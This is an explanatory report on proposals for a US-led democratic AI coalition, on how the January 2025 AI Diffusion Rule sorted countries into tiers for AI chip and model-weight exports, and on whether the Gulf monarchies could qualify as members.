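# Membership of a Democratic AI Coalition and the Place of the Gulf Autocracies

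## What would a democratic AI coalition be, and what does membership give a state?

A democratic AI coalition is a proposed bloc of states, led by the United States, that would keep the lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and share the resulting benefits. No treaty has created one, and the idea comes from essays, think-tank reports and company policy papers. Its defenders usually justify it on the grounds that its members are democracies, unlike China, the rival they have in mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the best-known version in October 2024 and called it the "entente strategy".

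American officials have meanwhile been deciding, through individual rules and deals, which countries get American AI hardware. They have courted several states, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which are hereditary monarchies with unelected rulers. Whether such states can belong to the coalition depends a good deal on what membership means, which in turn depends on what it takes to build advanced AI.

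### What a country needs to build advanced AI

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer starts with random weights, runs text or computer code through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words takes more arithmetic than ordinary processors could finish in a useful time. AI chips are fast enough because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and developers connect tens of thousands of them in a data centre to work on a single model. In a May 2026 paper on American leadership in AI, Anthropic called access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and gains if they run short of chips, but AI developers do depend on chips.

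Very few firms can supply the best AI chips. American companies, Nvidia above all, design them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the United States shares its advantage in chipmaking with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. So even the United States, the strongest candidate to lead the bloc, could not supply the chips alone.

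Electricity is the next constraint. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts. A cluster of 100,000 needs up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and perhaps twice that with the other server hardware, the network and the cooling. Slow permits and crowded grids make that much power hard to find quickly in the United States. A country with capital, spare energy and a government that can approve a site in weeks can contribute to a coalition even if nobody there has trained a leading model.

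Training produces a set of weights, which are much easier to copy and move than the hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, though serving it to millions of users still takes a great many chips.

### How American law grants or refuses chips

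Chips are the easiest of these ingredients for a government to control because they are physical objects, they come from a handful of companies, and a buyer needs thousands of them. The United States controls them through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods and technologies that includes any chip above a certain level of performance. For each item, BIS specifies which destinations require a licence, meaning government permission for a particular shipment. The seller applies, and BIS reviews the application with other departments, then approves it, rejects it, or approves it with conditions. The conditions can be extensive, and may cover who runs the data centre, who may use the chips, how the owner guards them and what the owner must report. BIS can also write a licence exception, a standing rule that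 removes the need for individual licences for favoured buyers or destinations.

American export controls apply outside the United States. They still apply to a controlled chip when its first buyer resells it to another country, and they cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology or tools. Washington can therefore block the sale of a chip that has never been in the United States.

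A state's place in export controls on AI chips is the closest thing to coalition membership yet written into law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls on exports of these chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including the Gulf monarchies, partly out of concern that chips would reach China through them. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers.

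### Where the coalition idea comes from

Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed the coalition in October 2020, before the current generation of AI models, in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), published in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They recalled that democracies had seemed ascendant at the start of the digital age, when people expected the internet to weaken dictators everywhere. Since then, they argued, China had overtaken the United States in facial and voice recognition, 5G networks, digital payments, quantum communications and commercial drones. The United States kept an edge in AI and semiconductor production but had fallen behind China in working out an overall strategy for using them. They argued that democracies had a long habit of working together, which autocracies lacked. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and at an event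 that month a colleague at CNAS (2020) introduced the proposed club as the "T-12", the name Cohen and Fontaine had given it. The twelve included India and Israel as well as treaty allies such as Japan and Germany.

CNAS's own report (2020), from the same month, had a different list. Its technology alliance of "tech-leading democracies" would begin with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union as a member in its own right. The criteria included a large economy and broad technological capability, so being a democracy was evidently not enough for membership. The list leaves out India, Israel and Taiwan, despite Taiwan's importance as a chipmaker.

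The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* noted that a small coalition of ten or twelve mostly Western countries would leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, the countries where Chinese and American technology compete for customers. This is a reason to widen the membership, but a wider coalition would soon include governments that are less democratic or not democratic at all.

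Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that powerful AI could do in medicine, economic development and government, proposes a coalition with an inner and an outer group. The inner group, made up of democracies, would first gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building fast, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use that advantage to acquire military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to a widening outer group of countries in return for their support for its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become more isolated, until even they would do better to give up the contest and take the same bargain.

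Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with states that promised not to use it for weapons. The comparison is relevant to membership because Atoms for Peace was never limited to democracies, and Iran received a research reactor through it under the Shah.

The essay gives no list of members and no test of who counts as a democracy. On a close reading, it requires democracy only of the inner group. A country in the outer circle has to support the coalition's strategy, which is a condition on its foreign policy, and Amodei does not say whether a monarchy could meet it while staying a monarchy. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* adds a condition on the democracies themselves. Its central demand, as The Decoder summarises it, is that they use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their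 autocratic adversaries. Amodei returned to the coalition in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its core was much the same as in 2024, with democracies sharing supply chains, denying access to adversaries and tightening controls on chips.

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole plan. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he notes that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, also uses the word "entente", and argues that the strategy would damage American national security regardless of its ethics. He objects to the race for a lead, so his argument would apply just as much to a coalition of impeccable democracies.

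### Five things that membership can mean

None of these texts describes an application form, and people who talk about countries being "in" the coalition mean quite different things by it.

Access often means permission to buy chips. A government or a local company imports them, owns them, and decides what to run on them within the terms of the licence. Export law deals most directly with this kind of access, and a state loses it first if Washington changes its policy.

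Hosting a large cluster differs from buying chips, because the chips in a data centre need not belong to anyone in the country where it stands. An American cloud company can fill a building abroad with its own chips and use them to serve customers on another continent. The host country gets investment and construction work, but it gets computing power only if the contract reserves some. Hosting also raises security questions that a small purchase does not, because the machines are on the host's soil and within reach of its police.

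A state can also join common export controls and supply chains, which means giving something up. In 2023, after long American persuasion, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, at some cost to their own manufacturers, whose Chinese customers were buying heavily. Neither country needed to host a giant cluster to do this. Their cooperation probably matters more to the strategy of denying chips to China than the cooperation of any country that only buys chips.

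A state can also own shares in AI companies. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds more than one per cent of Nvidia, which entitles it to dividends and a vote at the annual meeting. The stake gives Norway no claim on Nvidia's chips and no part in American export policy. A large stake in a private AI developer could bring more influence, depending on the terms, but some companies sell shares with few or no votes, so even a large investment may not bring much control.

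The last meaning is a say in decisions, such as whom to admit, how fast to build, or what to do with a military lead once the coalition has one. Membership in a body like NATO gives a state this kind of say, since each ally can block a decision. It is also the rarest of the five. Amodei's 2024 essay sets out no council or voting rule, and under American export law BIS may consult allied governments but does not need their consent.

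The distinctions matter for the autocracies. Selling chips to a monarchy for its hospitals and oil company is a commercial decision with some risk, and an argument for doing so may not help justify giving the monarchy a vote on how a decisive military advantage is used.

### How researchers rate the candidates

If democracy is the test, somebody has to say which states pass. Two organisations publish the ratings that most people use.

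Freedom House, a Washington non-profit, scores each country on 25 indicators worth up to 4 points each. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives political rights 40 of the 100 points and civil liberties 60, but weighs the two totals equally when labelling a country Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Countries with the same score can therefore get different labels. Albania and Bhutan both have 69 points, but only Bhutan, which scores higher on political rights, is Free.

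The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg relies on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) ranks 179 countries and territories on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The report also sorts regimes into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty election for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but they are not free and fair enough to count as democratic. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections, and a liberal democracy also has effective courts and legislatures, protected civil liberties and equality before the law.

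The table gives the ratings for 2025, with the Freedom House scores from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

| State | Freedom House (0–100) | V-Dem index (0–1) and rank | V-Dem regime type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 93, Free | 0.70, 29th | Liberal democracy |
| United States | 81, Free | 0.57, 51st | Electoral democracy |
| Israel | 73, Free | 0.59, 48th | Electoral democracy |
| India | 62, Partly Free | 0.26, 105th | Electoral autocracy |
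| Singapore | 48, Partly Free | 0.36, 87th | Electoral autocracy |
| Qatar | 25, Not Free | 0.09, 151st | Closed autocracy |
| UAE | 18, Not Free | 0.08, 155th | Closed autocracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 9, Not Free | 0.05, 167th | Closed autocracy |

The two organisations disagree about the middle of the table, where Freedom House puts India well above Singapore and V-Dem puts Singapore above India. Sources also differ on whether India counts as a democracy. The cut-offs between regime types deserve some suspicion too. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call them arbitrary in a commentary printed in the same report, and Singapore is classed as an electoral autocracy even though its score of 0.36 is higher than that of Bolivia, an electoral democracy at 0.35.

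The United States is the bloc's proposed leader, but its score on V-Dem's index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, the largest annual drop in the country's history. The main causes were weaker media freedom and a Congress that failed to hold the president to account. A coalition that admitted only V-Dem's liberal democracies would include Taiwan, Japan and Germany but exclude the United States, Britain and Canada. Those three score close enough to the threshold that measurement error could explain their exclusion.

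The Gulf monarchies are clearer cases. Both organisations place Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia in their lowest category and rank them in the same order. Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 9 points, the same as China. On V-Dem's narrower index of elections and political freedoms, Nord and colleagues rank Qatar 178th and Saudi Arabia 179th, the last two places, below China and North Korea.

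## What did the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 offer each group of countries?

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, including Britain and Japan, with some exceptions. A country's access depended on which exceptions its buyers could use. Eighteen partners of the United States, which commentators call tier 1, could go on buying the chips almost freely. China and the other states under an American arms embargo (tier 3) remained barred from buying them. Every other country, from Poland to the UAE (tier 2), got a limited allowance of computing power, which approved companies could exceed.

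In the preamble to the rule, formally titled the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it wanted the most advanced American models to leave the country only under strict security, and the clusters that train such models to be located in "destinations that pose comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse". Diversion means that chips, or the use of them, pass to someone not allowed to have them. BIS was concerned about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. But it also argued that the world would miss much of the benefit of AI if foreign firms could not get chips in quantity, and that American developers might have to build abroad to stay ahead. Much of the rule's complexity comes from trying to serve all these aims at once.

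Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, and until January 2026 to meet its most demanding security conditions. They never had to do either, because in the days before the May deadline BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The rule remains the most detailed statement by any American government of how much computing power each country should get.

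### The controls of 2023 and 2024

Before the rule, the licence requirement covered only part of the world. An extension in October 2023 applied it to countries in three BIS groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for a few close partners. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are in D:4, the group for countries that concern Washington over missile technology. A company in Abu Dhabi therefore needed BIS's permission to buy Nvidia's best chips, while a company in Warsaw, Delhi or São Paulo did not.

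BIS also required a licence for any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the firm operated, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by taking delivery in a third country. This requirement remained in force after the Diffusion Rule ended. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), it dates from 17 November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applies.

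Licensing each shipment separately suits data centres poorly because their owners may need tens of thousands of chips over several years. In October 2024, BIS therefore opened its validated end user programme to data centres, including those in the Gulf. Once BIS has vetted a company, suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each shipment, as long as the company meets security and reporting conditions. The Diffusion Rule took over this programme and divided it into national and universal versions.

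BIS justified extending the licence requirement to the whole world by pointing to public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls.

### How the rule measures computing power

The rule sets most of its limits in total processing performance (TPP), because a simple count of chips would treat an old model and a new one alike. The formula for a chip is:

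TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what it does when training a model. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2 and why 2 × MacTOPS is the speed printed on the data sheet.

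Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Many AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying the speed by the bit length cancels out this difference. If the results still differ, the highest one counts. BIS disregards the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The new worldwide licence requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if they had enough performance for their area. A cluster's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs.

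The rule's ordinary allocation for a tier 2 country was 790 million TPP (total processing performance). One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the allocation covered about 49,900 H100s, which matches press reports of about 50,000 chips. It would cover only about 25,000 chips that were twice as powerful.

### Tier 1: eighteen partners with almost free access

Besides the United States, BIS listed twelve partners in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland) and six elsewhere (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand). BIS said that these places had measures against diversion and had firms likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests.

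A company in a tier 1 country could buy any number of chips without a licence, as long as its ultimate parent was also in tier 1. The French subsidiary of an Emirati firm would not have qualified. The buyer had to sign a certificate once, promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside tier 1 without permission and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Suppliers had to send the certificate to BIS only for buyers whose chips added up to 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

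Companies from tier 1 countries could also apply for universal validated status, which let them build data centres in tier 2 countries, and they could store the weights of advanced models there under security conditions. Companies from tier 2 countries could not do either on the same terms.

### Tier 2: rations for most of the world

Tier 2 covered all other countries, including Israel, India, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf monarchies. The licence requirement was new for countries such as Poland and India. The Gulf monarchies had needed licences since 2023, and the rule added a published cap on chip exports to them.

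A licence exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. That is enough for a university or a hospital group, but far too little to train a leading model. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, since distributors could not use the exception. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent, so a company could not increase its quota by setting up subsidiaries. Chips bought under the exception did not count towards the country allocation, which covered only licensed chips.

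It is unclear whether Gulf buyers could have used this exception, because two parts of the rule conflict. The section that creates the exception bars only arms-embargoed countries, Macau and companies based in them. But the general restrictions on licence exceptions list those that exporters may use for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, and the small-order exception is not on the list. Read literally, the restrictions would have excluded the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The omission was probably a drafting error, since the preamble describes the exception as open to all but the arms-embargoed states and Macau.

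For larger orders a buyer needed a licence, and BIS would presume in favour of granting it until the country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP. After that it would refuse. The allocation was a single total for 2025 to 2027, though chips that failed or left the country stopped counting towards it. Every tier 2 country had the same allocation, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Malta. An applicant had to show a purchase order for real chips, and the licence would normally last a year, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation without using it.

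**Government-to-government assurances.** A government that promised Washington it would protect its chips in line with American security interests could receive up to double its allocation, for a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP, or nearly 100,000 H100s. BIS included a list for such countries in the rule but had named none when it published the rule.

A company that wanted more than a share of a country's allocation could ask BIS to approve it as a **national validated end user** there. It then had its own limit, which rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS evidently set these limits as numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. At 15,825 TPP a chip, almost exactly the H100's rating, the first and last limits equal 40,000 and 320,000 chips, and the seven quarterly limits in between also convert to round numbers.

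By 2027, a single validated company could have installed more than six times as much computing power in a country as the ordinary allocation allowed all licensed buyers there combined. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that a validated company's chips would not count against the country's allocation. The rule also did not limit the number of validated companies. Three of them in the UAE could in principle have installed a total of 960,000 H100s, and the ordinary allocation of 50,000 chips per country would then have covered only a small part of the computing power there.

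BIS set the company limits about twelve months, or one model generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It intended the delay to give officials time to study the risks of each generation before the means to build it spread.

**Universal validated end users.** A company based in tier 1 could instead obtain one approval for data centres throughout tiers 1 and 2. It had no fixed limit in TPP. The rule limited how it spread its computing power across the world:

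- It could place at most 25 per cent outside tier 1.
- It could place at most 7 per cent in any single tier 2 country.
- An American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

These percentages applied to everything the company owned, including the AI chips of its parent and subsidiaries. Press accounts that gave the limits as 75 per cent in tier 1 and 7 per cent in any one other country were therefore correct, although the 75 per cent included computing power in the United States. French and Japanese companies did not have to keep half their computing power at home.

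| Route into a tier 2 country | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | One buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–27 | All licensed buyers in the country | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Allocation with full government assurances | All licensed buyers in the country | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validation, end of 2025 | One company in one country | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
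| National validation, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Universal validation | One tier 1 company | 7 per cent of its total per country | Depends on the company |

Another exception covered makers of chips and servers. Private companies in tier 1 or tier 2 could receive controlled chips to develop, assemble or store them, but not to train models, and these chips did not count towards any cap. The exception kept supply chains open through countries such as Malaysia. State-controlled firms could not use it.

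### What a validated company had to promise

Validation came with many conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, reproduces them in full.

Many of the requirements dealt with the building and its staff. A data centre had to meet the controls behind FedRAMP High, the standard that American agencies apply to cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response time of fifteen minutes. The company needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, which matters most where the host government might try to seize them. It also had to vet everyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the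 government, military or intelligence services of a tier 3 country.

The company also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese firms, report joint ventures with them, and disclose all but very small Chinese shareholdings. An applicant for national status also had to explain how it would prove that its chips were still in the approved country. The rule suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since they would take longer if a chip had been moved abroad.

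Every validated company had to report its chips to BIS twice a year and open its records to inspection, and national ones also had to hand over a list of customers. Every company also needed a record of respecting human rights, or at least a credible plan for doing so, and had to make sure that nobody used its chips for "repression of democracy", including through censorship and unlawful surveillance. The company had this duty even where the customer most likely to misuse the chips was the host government. The rule did not explain how a state-owned data centre operator in an autocracy was supposed to refuse its owner.

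The main text says that BIS "may" seek assurances from a government before it grants a company national status, but the supplement makes an arrangement between that government and the United States a condition of eligibility. If either side withdrew, BIS could revoke the status of national validated companies in that country and stop universal validated companies from operating there.

### Tier 3: no change for the arms-embargoed states

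BIS kept its strict rules for Macau and the countries in group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would presume that any application to send advanced data-centre chips to these places should be denied, as should any application from a company based in one of them that wanted the chips elsewhere. A Chinese cloud firm's subsidiary in Dubai was therefore in tier 3 in practice, and could not use any of the tier 2 routes, including the one for small orders.

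Exporters could still ship certain weaker chips, or chips not designed for data centres, if they first notified BIS of the planned sale and officials raised no objection.

### The control on model weights

Until January 2025 American export law had no specific control on the weights of an AI model. The Diffusion Rule created one for models whose training took at least 10^26 mathematical operations. The control applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

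The rule includes a method for estimating how many operations training takes. For each piece of training data, a simple model performs about two operations per weight to produce its output and another four to calculate how the weights should change. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. A language model with one trillion weights, all used at every step, would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or word fragments.

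Exporting such weights to any country required a licence, but an exception let companies based in tier 1 hold them in tier 1, or in a tier 2 country if the facility met the security conditions. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to anyone else, so a company based in Riyadh or Singapore could have bought thousands of chips but would probably not have received the weights of a leading American model. The control also covered weights that foreign developers trained outside the United States on chips subject to American export law.

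The rule exempted published model weights. BIS judged that open models did more good than harm for the time being, but said the government would keep monitoring the risks and might act if they grew. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal them. The control would therefore have loosened as open models improved. In January 2025, BIS knew of no published model trained with 10^26 operations.

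A developer could also train a published model further without coming under the control, up to a limit. The binding text sets that limit at 25 per cent of a reference amount or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever is higher, but the preamble gives the second figure as 2 × 10^25.

The rule restricted possession of AI far more than its use. Customers in tier 2 countries could keep using advanced American models over the internet without any new restriction. They could send questions to a model in Virginia, for example, but could not have a copy of the model.

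The ordinary chip allocation alone would not have stopped a tier 2 country from training a model that met BIS's own definition of advanced. If the country put all 50,000 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, they would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and reach the weight threshold of 10^26 operations in roughly two months. BIS seems to have relied on leading developers moving well beyond this scale, since it expected them to use much larger clusters before the end of the decade. It could also attach conditions to individual licences. Validated companies could own far more chips, but they could not train models above the threshold outside tier 1 without authorisation.

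### An American data centre in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American cloud company owned AI chips with the computing power of one million H100s and wanted to put some of them in Abu Dhabi. With universal validated status, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. Another 250,000 could go to the United States or any of the eighteen partners. The last 250,000 could go to tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 of them to the UAE.

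Seventy thousand H100s is more than the UAE's entire ordinary allocation, and these chips would not have counted against it. The whole site would draw perhaps 100 megawatts, which is substantial for a data centre but modest for a country hoping to become a world centre of AI. To add more chips there, the company would have had to add them elsewhere too, because each chip in Abu Dhabi required about thirteen outside the country. To run 200,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi, a company would have needed nearly 2.9 million worldwide.

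The 7 per cent limit favoured the largest cloud companies. A smaller American firm with 100,000 H100s could have placed only 7,000 in the UAE.

Such a firm could instead have applied for national status, which BIS said was open to companies from anywhere outside tier 3, "with certain limitations" that it did not spell out. National status had no percentage limit. It would have allowed an American company up to 100,000 H100s in the UAE by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, if Washington and Abu Dhabi had reached the necessary arrangement. Universal status would therefore have allowed more chips in the UAE in 2027 only if the company owned about 4.6 million H100s or more. A company probably could not have combined the two statuses, since the percentages for universal status covered all the computing power it owned.

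An Emirati firm could also have owned the chips. The American company's percentage limits covered only chips that it or its corporate group owned, so it could have operated a data centre full of someone else's chips. Both the Emirati owner and the American operator would then have needed national status.

Under any of these arrangements, the company would have needed BIS's authorisation to train a new model above the 10^26-operation threshold in Abu Dhabi. It could have adapted an existing model there, using up to a quarter of the operations used in its original training. It could also have stored the weights of its best model there and used them to serve customers across the Gulf and South Asia. An Emirati firm that both owned and operated its data centre could not have held those weights.

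## Did the rule sort countries by democracy, by alliance or by something else?

All eighteen tier 1 partners were democracies in January 2025, but BIS left most of the world's democracies out of the tier. Poland, a NATO member that borders both Russia and Ukraine, got the same chip allocation as Saudi Arabia. The rule's criteria concern technology security and common interests, and none of them mentions how a country is governed.

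### The written criteria

BIS required tier 1 countries to have government measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" that would lead their firms to put advanced AI to suitable uses. The passage on chips describes these as uses that advance the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies, while the passage on model weights, which introduces the same eighteen partners, refers to uses with economic benefits. BIS published no scores, thresholds or country assessments, so outsiders cannot check why Spain passed and Portugal failed.

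The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, gives much the same conditions and calls the eighteen "key allies and partners". The word "partners" was needed because Taiwan and Ireland have no defence treaty with the United States.

Neither document makes free elections a condition. The preamble to the rule mentions authoritarianism once, quoting an October 2024 presidential memorandum which warned that misused AI could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide". That warning concerns how people might use AI, and BIS did not make it a test for countries. The human rights conditions applied to companies seeking validated status, so a firm in Lisbon would have faced the same ones as a firm in Riyadh.

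Analysts inferred from the list of tier 1 countries that a place in the chip supply chain mattered, though the rule does not state this as a condition either. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a sympathetic analysis from a Washington think tank, tier 1 combined the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), close NATO allies, and countries with a key role in making AI hardware. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), divided the group in nearly the same way.

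### Three explanations compared

The table compares tier 1 with three possible criteria: democracy, alliance and chipmaking. For democracy, it uses Freedom House's ratings for 2024, the last full year before the rule. For alliance, it counts the members of NATO and the six countries in Asia and the Pacific that have defence treaties with the United States: Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Thailand. For chipmaking, it uses the five countries that CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* lists as controlling key chokepoints: the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. All counts exclude the United States.

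| Test | Tier 1 partners that pass (of 18) | States outside tier 1 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Free by Freedom House | 18 | 66 |
| NATO member | 12 | 19 |
| Treaty ally in Asia or the Pacific | 4 | 2 |
| Treaty ally of either kind | 16 | 21 |
| Treaty ally and rated Free | 16 | 14 |
| Controls a chipmaking chokepoint | 5 | 0 |

Every country BIS let in was a democracy, but it also kept out 66 democracies. Some of these are tiny states such as Tuvalu that have no use for a large cluster, but they also include Switzerland, Chile and South Africa. Nearly all were in tier 2, though on a literal reading of the rule Cyprus fell into tier 3 because it was still on the American arms-embargo list.

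BIS may have treated democracy as necessary but not sufficient. The seven treaty allies that Freedom House did not rate Free (Albania, Hungary, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Türkiye, the Philippines and Thailand) were all left out of tier 1, as one would expect if democracy were required. But none of the seven had much of an AI industry, and BIS could have excluded them on its written criteria without considering their politics.

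Alliance fits the tiers better than democracy does. About 43 per cent of treaty allies were in tier 1, compared with 21 per cent of Free countries. But alliance does not explain why Taiwan and Ireland, which are not treaty allies, were in tier 1, or why nineteen NATO members were in tier 2. (Carnegie's analysis put the number at almost two dozen, which is too high.) Adding the Latin American members of the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact, would make the fit worse, since BIS put none of them in tier 1.

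Chipmaking explains why Taiwan was in tier 1, and BIS left out no country that controlled a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. But chipmaking doesn't explain why New Zealand and Norway were included. A looser test that counted any notable chip firm, factory or research centre would cover Ireland, Belgium, Britain, France and Italy, but it would also cover Israel, Singapore, Malaysia and Austria, which BIS put in tier 2.

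Of the three, alliance fits best, particularly when combined with democracy, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Tier 1 more closely matches a group of fourteen countries that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, share intercepted communications: the Five Eyes plus Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. All of them except the United States were in tier 1. Of the other five tier 1 countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can be explained by their chip industries, which leaves only Finland and Ireland unexplained.

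The match may be partly luck, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that fits. India, Singapore and Thailand reportedly belonged to a similar group for the Pacific, and they were in tier 2. Still, the match is consistent with BIS's criteria. Washington already trusted the governments in the matching group with secrets, which probably made it easier to trust them with chips. Harithas makes a related point about Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had become important investors in AI but remained outside the West's intelligence-sharing arrangements.

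The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) offers another explanation, that the eighteen had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington's policy on China. Lithuania and Spain fit this explanation poorly. Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, and China responded with a trade blockade, yet BIS put Lithuania in tier 2. Spain was in tier 1, although its prime minister had urged the EU in September 2024 to reconsider its tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

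### Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states

The rule put ten European Union members in tier 1 and left the other seventeen outside it. Every country that had joined the EU since 2004 was among the seventeen, as Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) pointed out in *USA nakładają ograniczenia na eksport zaawansowanych układów scalonych*, a commentary for a Polish foreign-policy institute. The seventeen also included Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and Austria. Freedom House rated all of the seventeen Free except Hungary.

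Harithas suggests that BIS unofficially screened for governments that had re-export controls like its own and the staff to enforce them. He adds that American officials saw parts of Eastern Europe as diversion risks. This explanation fits the written criteria and might account for the exclusion of a country with a weak customs service, but it is harder to apply to Portugal, which borders only Spain, or to Luxembourg.

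BIS's own country list is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. Its export rules already gave the most favourable treatment to Country Group A:5, which in January 2025 included Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states, along with Switzerland and India. BIS evidently trusted these countries with many other sensitive goods, and it did not explain why AI chips were different.

A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supported a system of tiers but disagreed with BIS about the risk. It argued that Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and much of Eastern Europe posed little danger of smuggling or bad governance.

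### Switzerland, Israel and Singapore

Switzerland was left out of tier 1, though it is as free as almost any country in that tier and its national supercomputing centre runs a machine called Alps with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Harithas thinks Switzerland's neutrality may have counted against it. But Ireland is also neutral and was in tier 1. Ireland hosts far more data centres for American cloud companies, as well as a large Intel factory, and these may have mattered more than either country's foreign policy.

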